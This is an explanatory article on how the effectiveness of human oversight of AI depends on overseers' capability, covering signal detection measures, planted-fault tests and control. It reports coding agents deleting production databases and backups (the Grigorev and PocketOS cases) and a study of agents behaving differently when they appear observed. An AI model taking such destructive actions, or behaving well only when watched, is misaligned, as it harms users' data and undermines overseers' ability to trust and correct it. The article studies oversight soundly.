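# How the effectiveness of human oversight of AI depends on the capability of the overseers

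## What human oversight of AI consists of

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist oversees a diagnostic tool when she rereads a scan that the software has marked. A programmer oversees a coding tool when he decides whether it may run a command. Companies rely on checks like these to catch faults that testing before release missed, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk.

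Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found that researchers had no common understanding of "human oversight" and proposed a working definition. They define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The aim is to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task to a sufficiently low level. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching a problem by luck does not count, and an organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so an overseer who sits at the screen all day and approves everything may achieve nothing.

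How much the overseer must achieve varies. Sometimes the overseer only needs to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Catching and overriding individual errors is harder. It is harder still to achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. Synergy requires the overseer to fix wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, since overriding good decisions adds errors.

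### Monitoring and intervention

Monitoring means observing what a system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or the norms of a profession. Intervention means correcting, blocking, reversing or halting what the system does. Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly to include flagging a case for someone else or retraining the system.

Monitoring and intervention form a loop in which the overseer gathers information, judges how serious the risk is, decides whether to act, and then watches what follows. Suppose a tool that searches head scans for bleeding in the brain flags a bleed where there is none. The radiologist spots the false alarm, judges that it could lead to needless treatment, and rewrites the report. AI safety researchers often call this pair of activities "control", which the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety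 Research Priorities* (2026) defines as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, observed that a person with no means of interfering, or with a broken stop button, can only watch the harm happen. A working button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They concluded that an effective overseer needs four things: power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Their example of the need for self-control is a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

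### Who oversees, and when

The overseer is often a domain expert who could do the task without the AI system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Other overseers know less about the subject but are trained in how AI systems fail.

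Developers and compliance staff oversee AI less directly. A developer may monitor a model for drift, a decline in its performance over time, and retrain it when drift appears. A hospital's compliance officer may read patient reports and order retraining.

Not every user of an AI system is an overseer. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), which reports on the 2025 seminar that produced the working definition, does not count a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot as an overseer, although the patient sees every answer. An employee who uses an AI system for work can be an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that recent products have made this distinction less clear. A person who gives a coding tool a task wants the task finished, but is also expected to approve the tool's steps and foresee their consequences.

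Oversight can take place at several points:

- Before an action, when the system waits for a person's approval. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop".
- During a task, when the system proceeds without waiting and a person watches and can stop it ("on the loop").
- Afterwards, when a reviewer examines finished outputs. The reviewer may look at all of them or a sample, or only at a decision that someone has contested.
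- On aggregated records, when a reviewer looks for patterns across days or weeks of activity.

The timing of oversight determines which problems an overseer can find and which they can still prevent. Unfair treatment of a group may show up only across many decisions, so a person who approves them one at a time is unlikely to notice it. But a later review cannot restore a file that the system has already permanently deleted.

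### Agents, and training on human judgements

Much of the recent concern is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build an agent by connecting a general-purpose model to tools and a memory, and adding software that lets it plan and act towards a goal. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in its definition that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". Buyers want agents partly because they need less supervision, which is in tension with the aim of overseeing them.

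Human judgement also shapes these systems before anyone uses them. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then refine it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge the model's outputs, and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. If a rater mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, training rewards the error. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which poor oversight of today's systems becomes training material for the next ones.

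### What an overseer can see

An AI system's visible behaviour is everything it does that people can observe or that is recorded. For an older system that predicts a single number, this may be only the number and perhaps a confidence estimate, while an agent leaves a much longer record.

| Kind of visible behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers and scores | A diagnostic tool gives a head scan a probability of haemorrhage |
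| Chain of thought | A model solving a riddle considers a pencil and a candle before it settles on a coffee bean |
| Plans | A coding agent lists the servers and databases that it is about to create |
| Tool calls | An agent enters a deletion command, along with the name of the folder to delete |
| Messages between agents | A planning agent passes a subtask to a second agent |
| Files and other content | An agent edits the code of a website |
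| Logs and summaries | A dashboard shows how a diagnostic tool's false alarms have changed over several months |

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The riddle comes from Bengio and colleagues, who also show a model without such reasoning answering "sugar cube". The chain of thought looks like the most useful item in the table because it seems to show the model's reasons, while the other items show only results, but those may not be the model's real reasons.

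The sheer volume of agents' records is a problem for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe these records as dense, long and scattered across components, and note that agents produce them faster than users can review them. In practice, an overseer may be unable to find the answer to even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another.

### Five preconditions

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for successful oversight. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is able to act and that a suitable intervention is feasible.

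A coding agent's request to run a command that would delete a production database (the live one that users depend on) tests all five. Something very similar happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses. He described it in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and Nolan (2026) covered the same incident for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Both versions rest largely on his own account.

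Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state" file that records which resources it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left that file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing system and began to rebuild it. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's state file now described the live system. The agent then proposed running a single `terraform destroy` as a quicker way to clean up. Grigorev agreed, and the command deleted the database holding years of course data.

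*Is the information available?* The command was in plain view, but the words `terraform destroy` don't show that a database is involved. The command was dangerous because the state file had changed in an earlier step. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of fragmentation, where the cues exist but lie in different places. A request that listed every resource due for deletion would have shown the danger on the same screen as the decision. Grigorev had asked for such a list earlier in the clean-up.

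*Does the overseer detect the problem?* Grigorev did not notice where the archive had gone. Earlier, he did notice that the agent planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. But he had switched off its requests for permission, and it was already building while he was still thinking about the number. Gaube and colleagues treat detection as a signal detection task, in which evidence builds up until it justifies an intervention. This also lets researchers measure detection, for example by the share of faults an overseer catches.

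*Does the overseer interpret it correctly?* Grigorev thought the command was a faster way to remove the duplicates. That was reasonable given what he believed about the state file, and the same command would have been harmless an hour earlier. Prior beliefs can also lead an overseer to discount a plain warning. The agent had initially recommended a separate Terraform project for the new work, but Grigorev overruled it to save money.

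*Is the overseer able to act?* Gaube and colleagues count authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation as parts of this ability, and at that moment he lacked the last. He had the authority to refuse, since he ran the project alone, and he had the skill, since he teaches Terraform. He said afterwards that he would never have run the command by hand with the production state in that folder, because he knows what it does. A junior employee might fail the same condition by seeing the danger but having no right to stop the command.

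*Is an intervention feasible?* Before he agreed, he could have refused and lost a few minutes. Afterwards he could do little, because deleting the database had also deleted its nightly backups. He recovered the data only because Amazon, which hosted it, still had a copy that customers cannot see, and Amazon took 24 hours to restore his access to it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, an agent erased the live data and backups of the start-up PocketOS in April 2026. Nobody had a chance to refuse the last step, because the hosting company's interface let the agent do this in one call without confirmation.

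Because these are preconditions, oversight fails if any one of them fails. If each of the five held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. That figure is illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent (a tired overseer is likely to miss one cue and misread the next), but it suggests how individually decent safeguards can be poor in combination. Grigorev's own remedies rely little on closer attention. He turned on deletion protection and began exporting a backup that does not depend on the database, so that one mistaken approval can do less damage.

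By his account, he could have read the agent's plan, its advice and the disastrous command, and he knew the tool better than most of its users. His expertise did not help him at the moment he needed it, and many people who approve an agent's commands have far less. Does showing what an AI system does make the system any safer if nobody capable checks it?

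## Whether visible behaviour is enough to make AI safer

Making an AI system's behaviour visible is arguably not enough to make it safer, because visibility alone does not change what the system does. It helps only when it leads to a correction, which requires someone who looks at the behaviour, recognises the fault and can stop it in time.

Visibility alone prevents no harm. Overseers also need the power to intervene, and they can lack it even when they appear to have it. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which seem to give an overseer influence but make no real difference. For example, an overseer may be able to raise objections in a workplace that ignores them by default.

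An overseer who is able to watch an AI system may not do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver could have watched the road, but investigators found that she was watching a television show on her phone.

People who check an AI's visible behaviour can still miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a browser agent that lists its steps and keeps screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put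 three items in a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser held two.

Someone who recognises a fault may still be unable to stop it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### The argument as a product of probabilities

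The same argument can take the form of a multiplication:

P(harm averted) = P(visible) × P(looked at) × P(recognised) × P(stopped in time)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. For example, P(recognised) is the chance that an overseer who is already looking at a visible fault realises that it is a fault. The formula covers only the harm that an overseer averts on the spot, so it leaves out safeguards like deletion protection, which work whether or not anyone is watching.

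As a hypothetical example, suppose 95% of faults are visible, and the overseer looks at 30% of those, recognises 60% of the faults they look at, and stops 80% of the ones they recognise. The product of these rates is 0.137, so the overseer averts about 14% of the harm.

| Change to the invented values | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Visibility rises from 0.95 to 1 | 14.4% |
| Share stopped in time rises from 0.80 to 1 | 17.1% |
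| Share recognised rises from 0.60 to 1 | 22.8% |
| Share looked at rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | 27.4% |

Perfect visibility adds less than one percentage point here, while doubling the share that the overseer looks at doubles the result. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the other factors could not lift it above 30%. Further logging can add little once most of the behaviour is already recorded, but visibility matters more when it starts low. If a system showed only a final score and hid four faults out of five, raising visibility from 0.20 to 0.95 would make oversight nearly five times as effective.

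The product is misleading in at least two ways. First, it uses a single average for each factor, although the subtlest faults tend to be both the least visible and the least recognisable. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, of which 800 are plain and 200 are subtle. All the plain faults are visible, but only 150 of the subtle ones are. The overseer looks at 30% of the visible faults of each kind, recognises 70% of the plain ones they look at and one in 15 of the subtle ones, and stops 80% of those they recognise. The averages are the same as those above, so the overseer still averts 13.7% of all faults, but this includes about 17% of the plain faults and only about 1% of the subtle ones. If each subtle fault does ten times as much damage as a plain one, the overseer averts less than 6% of the damage.

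The other problem is that the factors affect one another, so a change meant to raise one can lower the next. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw the weight the model put on features such as floor area. The model priced apartments with an odd layout (more bathrooms than bedrooms) much too high, and in the first experiment the people who could see the weights were worse at correcting this error.

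The researchers suspected information overload. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out the odd layouts, and the difference essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople, and specialists might cope better with the extra detail. Still, the note helped by directing attention to the right thing, without making the model any more visible.

Something similar may hold for chains of thought. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI model's answers to exam problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. People who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 76% of the correct answers, against 61% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups rejected slightly under half of the wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people,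 so the study could have missed a small effect. On these figures, visible reasoning made people more likely to accept correct answers but no better at catching wrong ones, which is what safety depends on.

### Does it have to be a capable overseer?

The argument says that visibility helps *only* when someone capable checks. There are several ways in which it might help without that.

A record that nobody read in time to prevent one harm can still prevent the next. Grigorev, the engineer whose coding agent deleted his database, protected the new one better. A fault that recurs also gives reviewers more than one chance to catch it. With the invented values above, the chance that an overseer sees and recognises a given fault is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 17%. If the fault occurs ten times and the chances are independent, there is an 85% chance that the overseer recognises it at least once. For the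 subtle faults in the example, that chance is only 14%. The true figures would probably be lower, because a person who fails to understand a fault once may well fail again.

So learning from records still requires a capable checker, but the checker is an investigator or developer with days to spare rather than an operator with seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this position as "over the loop", where people set objectives and review aggregate performance. Such review scales well, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late, which doesn't help those individuals if the harm is permanent.

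Being watched might also change how a system behaves. People often act differently when they know they are being observed, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports a "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect" in agents built on language models, whose behaviour shifts systematically when the context presents them as under observation. If the shift is for the better, visibility prevents harm even when nobody looks, and the argument's opening premise is false. This seems to be an exception, at least in principle.

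In practice, it is hard to rely on an AI system behaving better when it appears to be observed. Its behaviour may change without improving, so a capable evaluator has to compare how it behaves with and without signs of an observer. The evaluator can do this before the system is deployed and need not be present afterwards. The effect also makes the record of the system's behaviour less useful, because if a system behaves well mainly when it appears to be observed, its visible behaviour is a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

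Outsiders such as journalists, academics and the people a decision affects may notice faults that the assigned overseer misses. They sometimes need no technical skill, since a person who receives a demand for a debt she doesn't owe knows her own income better than any official does. But recognising a fault doesn't give an outsider the power to correct it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

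When outsiders check an AI system, the capability to oversee it may be split between an outsider who recognises the fault and an insider, regulator or court who can act on it. Each party may then assume the other is doing the job, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Finally, an automated monitor, meaning an AI model or simpler program that checks another system, could in principle look at everything, which would raise the second factor in the product to nearly 1. It would still need to recognise faults, and a person or system would have to respond when it found one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring an agent needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

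A machine can also decide which cases a person needs to see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the program decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people choosing from such a set were more accurate than people choosing freely. The capable checker here is a combination of the program, the person and whoever verified that the program's guarantee holds. The argument therefore holds if "someone capable" includes machines, but it doesn't require the checker to be human.

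### When weak oversight is worse than none

In the arguments discussed so far, an incapable overseer is at worst ineffective. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a weak overseer can leave people less safe than they would be with no overseer.

The reasoning is that people take more risks when they believe someone is checking. Suppose an overseer averts 13.7% of the harm, as in the example. If the overseer's presence leads an organisation to test the system less or use it more widely, and 16% more faults get through as a result, the benefit is cancelled. If the overseer averted 80% of the harm, it would take about five times as many faults to cancel the benefit. False assurance therefore matters most when the overseer is least capable, because a small increase in faults is enough to cancel the benefit of weak oversight.

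There is decent evidence that a human presence reassures people, whether or not it should. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool, but only one has doctors review the tool's treatment plans. If those doctors can't tell when the tool is wrong, their approval doesn't make it more accurate, but patients may still trust their hospital more. The article reports strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that it reduces risk.

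This reassurance doesn't seem to depend much on the checker's competence. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), a study of a tool that analyses political speeches, people trusted the tool more when humans validated its output. Telling them that the validators were data journalists did not make them rate the tool as more accurate. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels alone can shift trust. Average trust in the writer of a comment was 3.69 when the label named a human, 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for AI. Those labels described who wrote the comment, which is not quite the same as who checked it.

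What overseers see can also falsely reassure them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an improved display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its visible reasoning was flawed.

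In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that they make flawed systems acceptable by promising a safeguard that the evidence doesn't support. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, in sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion and the tool came with a list of concerns about it. Green objected that if the court would not allow COMPAS without a judge's oversight, there was little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. Research on risk assessments in several US jurisdictions found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

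Green also argues that nominal oversight gives people responsibility without control. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man based solely on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's vendors blamed its human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the operators, because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

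Sterz and colleagues give a reason to think blame of this kind is often misplaced. On their account, an overseer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control the job requires is not morally responsible for reducing the risk, even if the job description says otherwise. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that even when an operator makes the final decision, the system may already have shaped what they pay attention to and how confident they are. Misplaced blame is unfair to the overseer and probably bad for safety too, because the people who could repair or withdraw the system have less reason to do so if the blame stops with the operator.

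A good reply is that the damage comes from the false belief about the overseer, not from the overseer. If everyone knew that an overseer caught only one fault in seven, nobody would use the overseer as an excuse to skip testing, and catching one in seven would still be better than catching none. Some overseers catch far more. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

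The evidence for the stronger claim is also uneven. Studies have measured how a human presence affects trust, but the evidence that trust leads to riskier decisions comes mostly from individual cases. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing when they expect people to catch the defects, and points to Watson for Oncology, IBM's tool for recommending cancer treatments. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the tool's errors, but many of them lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The case shows misplaced reliance on human checkers, but not that IBM would have tested the tool more thoroughly, or withheld it, if no doctor had been there to check. Nobody seems to have measured how many flawed systems governments or companies would have rejected without the promise of oversight.

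It is therefore plausible that weak oversight can be worse than none, and likely in some settings, but this isn't a general rule. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the overseers. He wants agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and he wants the public to review and approve that case. An agency that followed this rule would have to find out how much its overseers catch, because their presence alone would no longer count as a safeguard. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) similarly asks for documented oversight, backed by training, that becomes more formal as the risk rises.

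## How the capacity of an overseer is measured

Measuring the share of faults an overseer catches requires someone else who knows where the faults are. The overseer's own reports leave out the faults they missed, so a long list of catches may mean that the overseer is very good or that the system has many faults. The measurement should also count the harmless items the overseer flags, because a person who rejects everything catches every fault but makes the system useless.

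### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check the outputs of AI systems, and counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

As an invented example, suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A checker looks at every action and either flags it or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes:

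| | Dangerous actions (10) | Harmless actions (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 8 hits | about 500 false alarms |
| Checker approves | 2 misses | about 9,490 correct approvals |

The detection rate, H, is the share of dangerous actions that the checker flags, here 80%. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that the checker flags, here 5%.

In the theory, each action gives the checker some amount of evidence of danger. Dangerous actions tend to give more of it than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The checker flags an action when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average dangerous action and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the two rates:

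d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The checker in the example therefore has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. A d′ of zero means that the checker flags dangerous and harmless actions equally often. The checker leans towards approving actions if c is positive and towards flagging them if c is negative.

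If sensitivity stays the same, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | c | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.7 of 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.40 | 8 of 10 | 500 |
| 95% | 20% | −0.40 | 9.5 of 10 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 44% | −1.08 | 9.9 of 10 | 4,360 |

Telling a checker to be more careful might raise the detection rate from 80% to 95% and quadruple the false alarms, without making the checker more capable. Better training or a clearer display could raise d′, allowing more catches at the same false alarm rate. So a higher detection rate is evidence of greater ability only if the false alarm rate has not also risen.

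The formulas assume that both kinds of action produce bell curves of equal width, which is at best roughly true. A d′ also describes a checker only in relation to particular material. A radiologist may spot large bleeds easily and small ones hardly at all, and any overseer's d′ is likely to fall as the AI system's mistakes become subtler. (Some researchers instead give overseers and AI systems Elo ratings, like those of chess players.)

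Measuring an overseer's capacity requires agreement on which items are bad. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), domain experts judged whether data analyses by AI agents contained major methodological errors. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When experts disagree this much, an overseer's detection rate depends heavily on whose verdict the tester treats as correct. Measuring how well overseers detect unfairness poses a similar problem, because the tester has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and misses.

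### Rare dangers and the cost of review

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here one in 1,000. At that rate, even a fairly good checker raises mostly false alarms. The checker in the example flags about 508 actions a day, of which eight are dangerous, so under 2% of its alarms are real. To make half its alarms real while still catching those eight, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.1%, which requires a d′ of about 4.

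Low base rates also make accuracy a poor measure. This checker is right about 95% of the time, while someone who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and catch nothing.

Reviewing all 10,000 actions at two minutes each also takes about 333 hours of work a day, which would require roughly 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If software with the same detection and false alarm rates checked the actions first and people reviewed only its alarms, their work would fall to about 17 hours. But either stage can miss dangerous actions. If the human reviewers also catch 80% of the dangerous actions they see, the two stages together catch 6.4 of the ten. This assumes that whether the software misses an action is unrelated to whether people would miss it.

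Whether such checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an alarm blocks the action, the original checker blocks about 62 harmless actions for every dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the danger is the loss of a production database and a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes, but not if both errors are minor annoyances.

### Why an approval rate is not a detection rate

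The approval rate is the share of an AI system's actions that an overseer approves. It doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the overseer catches. An overseer who approves 9,990 of the 10,000 actions, or 99.9%, may have rejected all ten dangerous ones or ten harmless ones. A lower approval rate is no more informative. Someone who rejects 5% of actions at random approves about as many as the checker in the example, but catches an average of one dangerous action every two days instead of eight a day.

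Checking the flagged items afterwards reveals the false alarms but not the misses. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical conference at which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The AI reviewers found every acceptable paper if none of the other 800 is good enough, but only 120 of 920, or 13%, if all of them are. The experts' acceptance rate is 60% however many of the 800 are good enough.

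The overlap between the reviewers' nominations narrows the range. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated six. The first reviewer therefore missed five of every six papers that the second nominated. If it also missed five of every six acceptable papers that the second did not nominate, the 30 it found there imply another 150 that nobody nominated. If the reviewers tend to notice the same papers, as similar AI models probably would, the number is higher than 150, and the three together found at most 44% of the acceptable papers.

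A random audit of the unflagged items is more direct. If experts read 192 of the 800 papers that the AI reviewers did not flag, they should find at least 36 acceptable ones on average, given the same assumption. The audit works because acceptable papers are common. In the agent example, only two dangerous actions a day remain among nearly 9,500 approved ones, so an audit of 192 has about a 4% chance of including either. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one on a given day, auditors would have to recheck more than three-quarters of the approved actions, which would take about 245 hours, and recognize every dangerous action they rechecked.

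### Tests with planted errors

An organisation can avoid this search by planting faults in places it knows. Similarly, airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners report them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the general form of such empirical tests for AI. Overseers monitor a system for a set time, and testers assess whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions.

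A tester could assess people who approve an agent's commands by planting faulty commands among the ordinary ones, drawing on past incidents to choose faults that vary in subtlety and severity. The planted commands should resemble ordinary ones in format and length, and appear at unpredictable points during normal work. Software has to intercept any that an overseer approves, so that the test does no damage. The tester also needs an expert to examine the ordinary commands that overseers flag, since some may have real faults and would otherwise count as false alarms.

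When overseers monitor agents, the tester has to decide how early they must notice a fault to get credit for catching it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the fault in failed runs of multi-agent systems. For most of those runs, human annotators had already labelled a decisive mistake. The fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, and in 37 of 88 runs it entered before the step the annotators had marked. A test that gave credit for spotting the final wrong answer would count overseers as successful even if they noticed nothing for most of the run.

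How many faults to plant is a harder question. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, the measured detection rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 100 faults and 80 catches, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Planting 100 faults at the natural rate of one in 1,000 would take 100,000 actions and over 3,300 hours of review. A tester who planted one in every 50 would need only 5,000 actions and about 167 hours. (A single fault can be enough when many people face it, as in a test that showed a dangerous command to 1,053 people, but this says little about any one of them.)

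A test in which faults are common can overestimate how well an overseer will catch rare ones, because people miss rare faults more often. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have found it in experiments where people search images for a target. Signal detection theory suggests one reason. If a checker with a d′ of 2.5 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold catches 89% of dangerous actions when half of all actions are dangerous. It catches about 37% when one in 50 is dangerous and about 6% when one in 1,000 is, because nearly all the actions that look dangerous are then harmless. Real overseers don't calculate their thresholds like this, and most would give more weight to a disaster than to a false alarm. But an overseer who keeps finding that suspicious actions are harmless still has good reason to become less suspicious.

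A test in which one item in 50 is faulty may overstate the share of faults the overseer catches in ordinary work, where faults are rarer. The measured d′ should carry over better than the detection rate if rarity mainly changes the overseer's threshold for reporting a fault. It may not carry over completely, since people also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing.

Unrepresentative faults can mislead even more. If a tester plants only plain faults, perhaps because they are easier to invent, the overseer in the earlier example would score 70%. The overseer's score across both kinds of fault, weighted by damage, would be only about 29%, because this overseer recognises few of the more harmful subtle faults. Reporting results separately for each kind of fault avoids hiding this, though a tester can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

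Overseers who know about the test may temporarily search harder, flag anything odd, or learn to recognise the planted faults from a quirk of formatting. Permanent testing at unpredictable times makes a temporary increase in effort less of a problem. It might also improve safety, since overseers who expect occasional planted faults have a reason to keep looking, but it creates a risk that someone will mistake a real emergency for a test.

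### What oversight has to beat

To show that oversight reduces harm, an organisation has to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. Three natural comparisons are the AI system alone, the person alone, and a person who accepts whatever the AI system recommends.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, while a person working alone would get 850 right. The person then oversees the system, corrects 60 of its 100 errors, and wrongly overturns 72 of its 900 correct decisions. The result is 888 correct decisions, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone. Comparing it only with the person's own score would make the oversight look successful. An overseer who accepted every decision would have got 900 right, but the organisation would have paid for oversight that changed nothing. That score is a useful baseline when testers score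 overseers on their final decisions, because reaching it takes no skill.

The overseer in this example reduced the system's wrong decisions from 100 to 40, but also made 72 correct decisions wrong. The overseer may still be worth having if the system's errors are much more harmful than the overseer's. Whether oversight beats a baseline therefore depends on the measure.

Real figures show the same dependence. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares how well an AI judge, a human reviewer and the two together judged whether a business agent had completed its task. For one agent, accuracy was 75.6% for the AI judge, 67.9% for the human and 82.1% for the combination. The share of uncompleted tasks that each method recognised as such is more relevant to safety. The published figures imply that this was about 87% for the AI judge, 65%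 for the human and 85% for the combination. Adding a human to the AI judge therefore improved accuracy, mostly because the combination recognised more of the completed tasks, but did not help to catch failures. For a second agent, the combination did catch more failures than the AI judge, about 86% against 78%. The comparison was observational, so differences in how the reviewers worked could explain part of these results.

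Showing that the combination beats every baseline does not show how much better it could have been. When two checkers make unrelated errors, combining their evidence in the best possible way gives a sensitivity of √(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are their individual sensitivities (d′). Two checkers with a d′ of 1.5 each could reach about 2.1 together. Bartlett, Duncan-Reid and McCarley (2023) note that people who use automated aids in detection tasks often fall short of the best possible performance. They tested one explanation from earlier research, which is that people move their threshold in the direction the aid suggests, but not far enough.

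### How much review a reliability target needs

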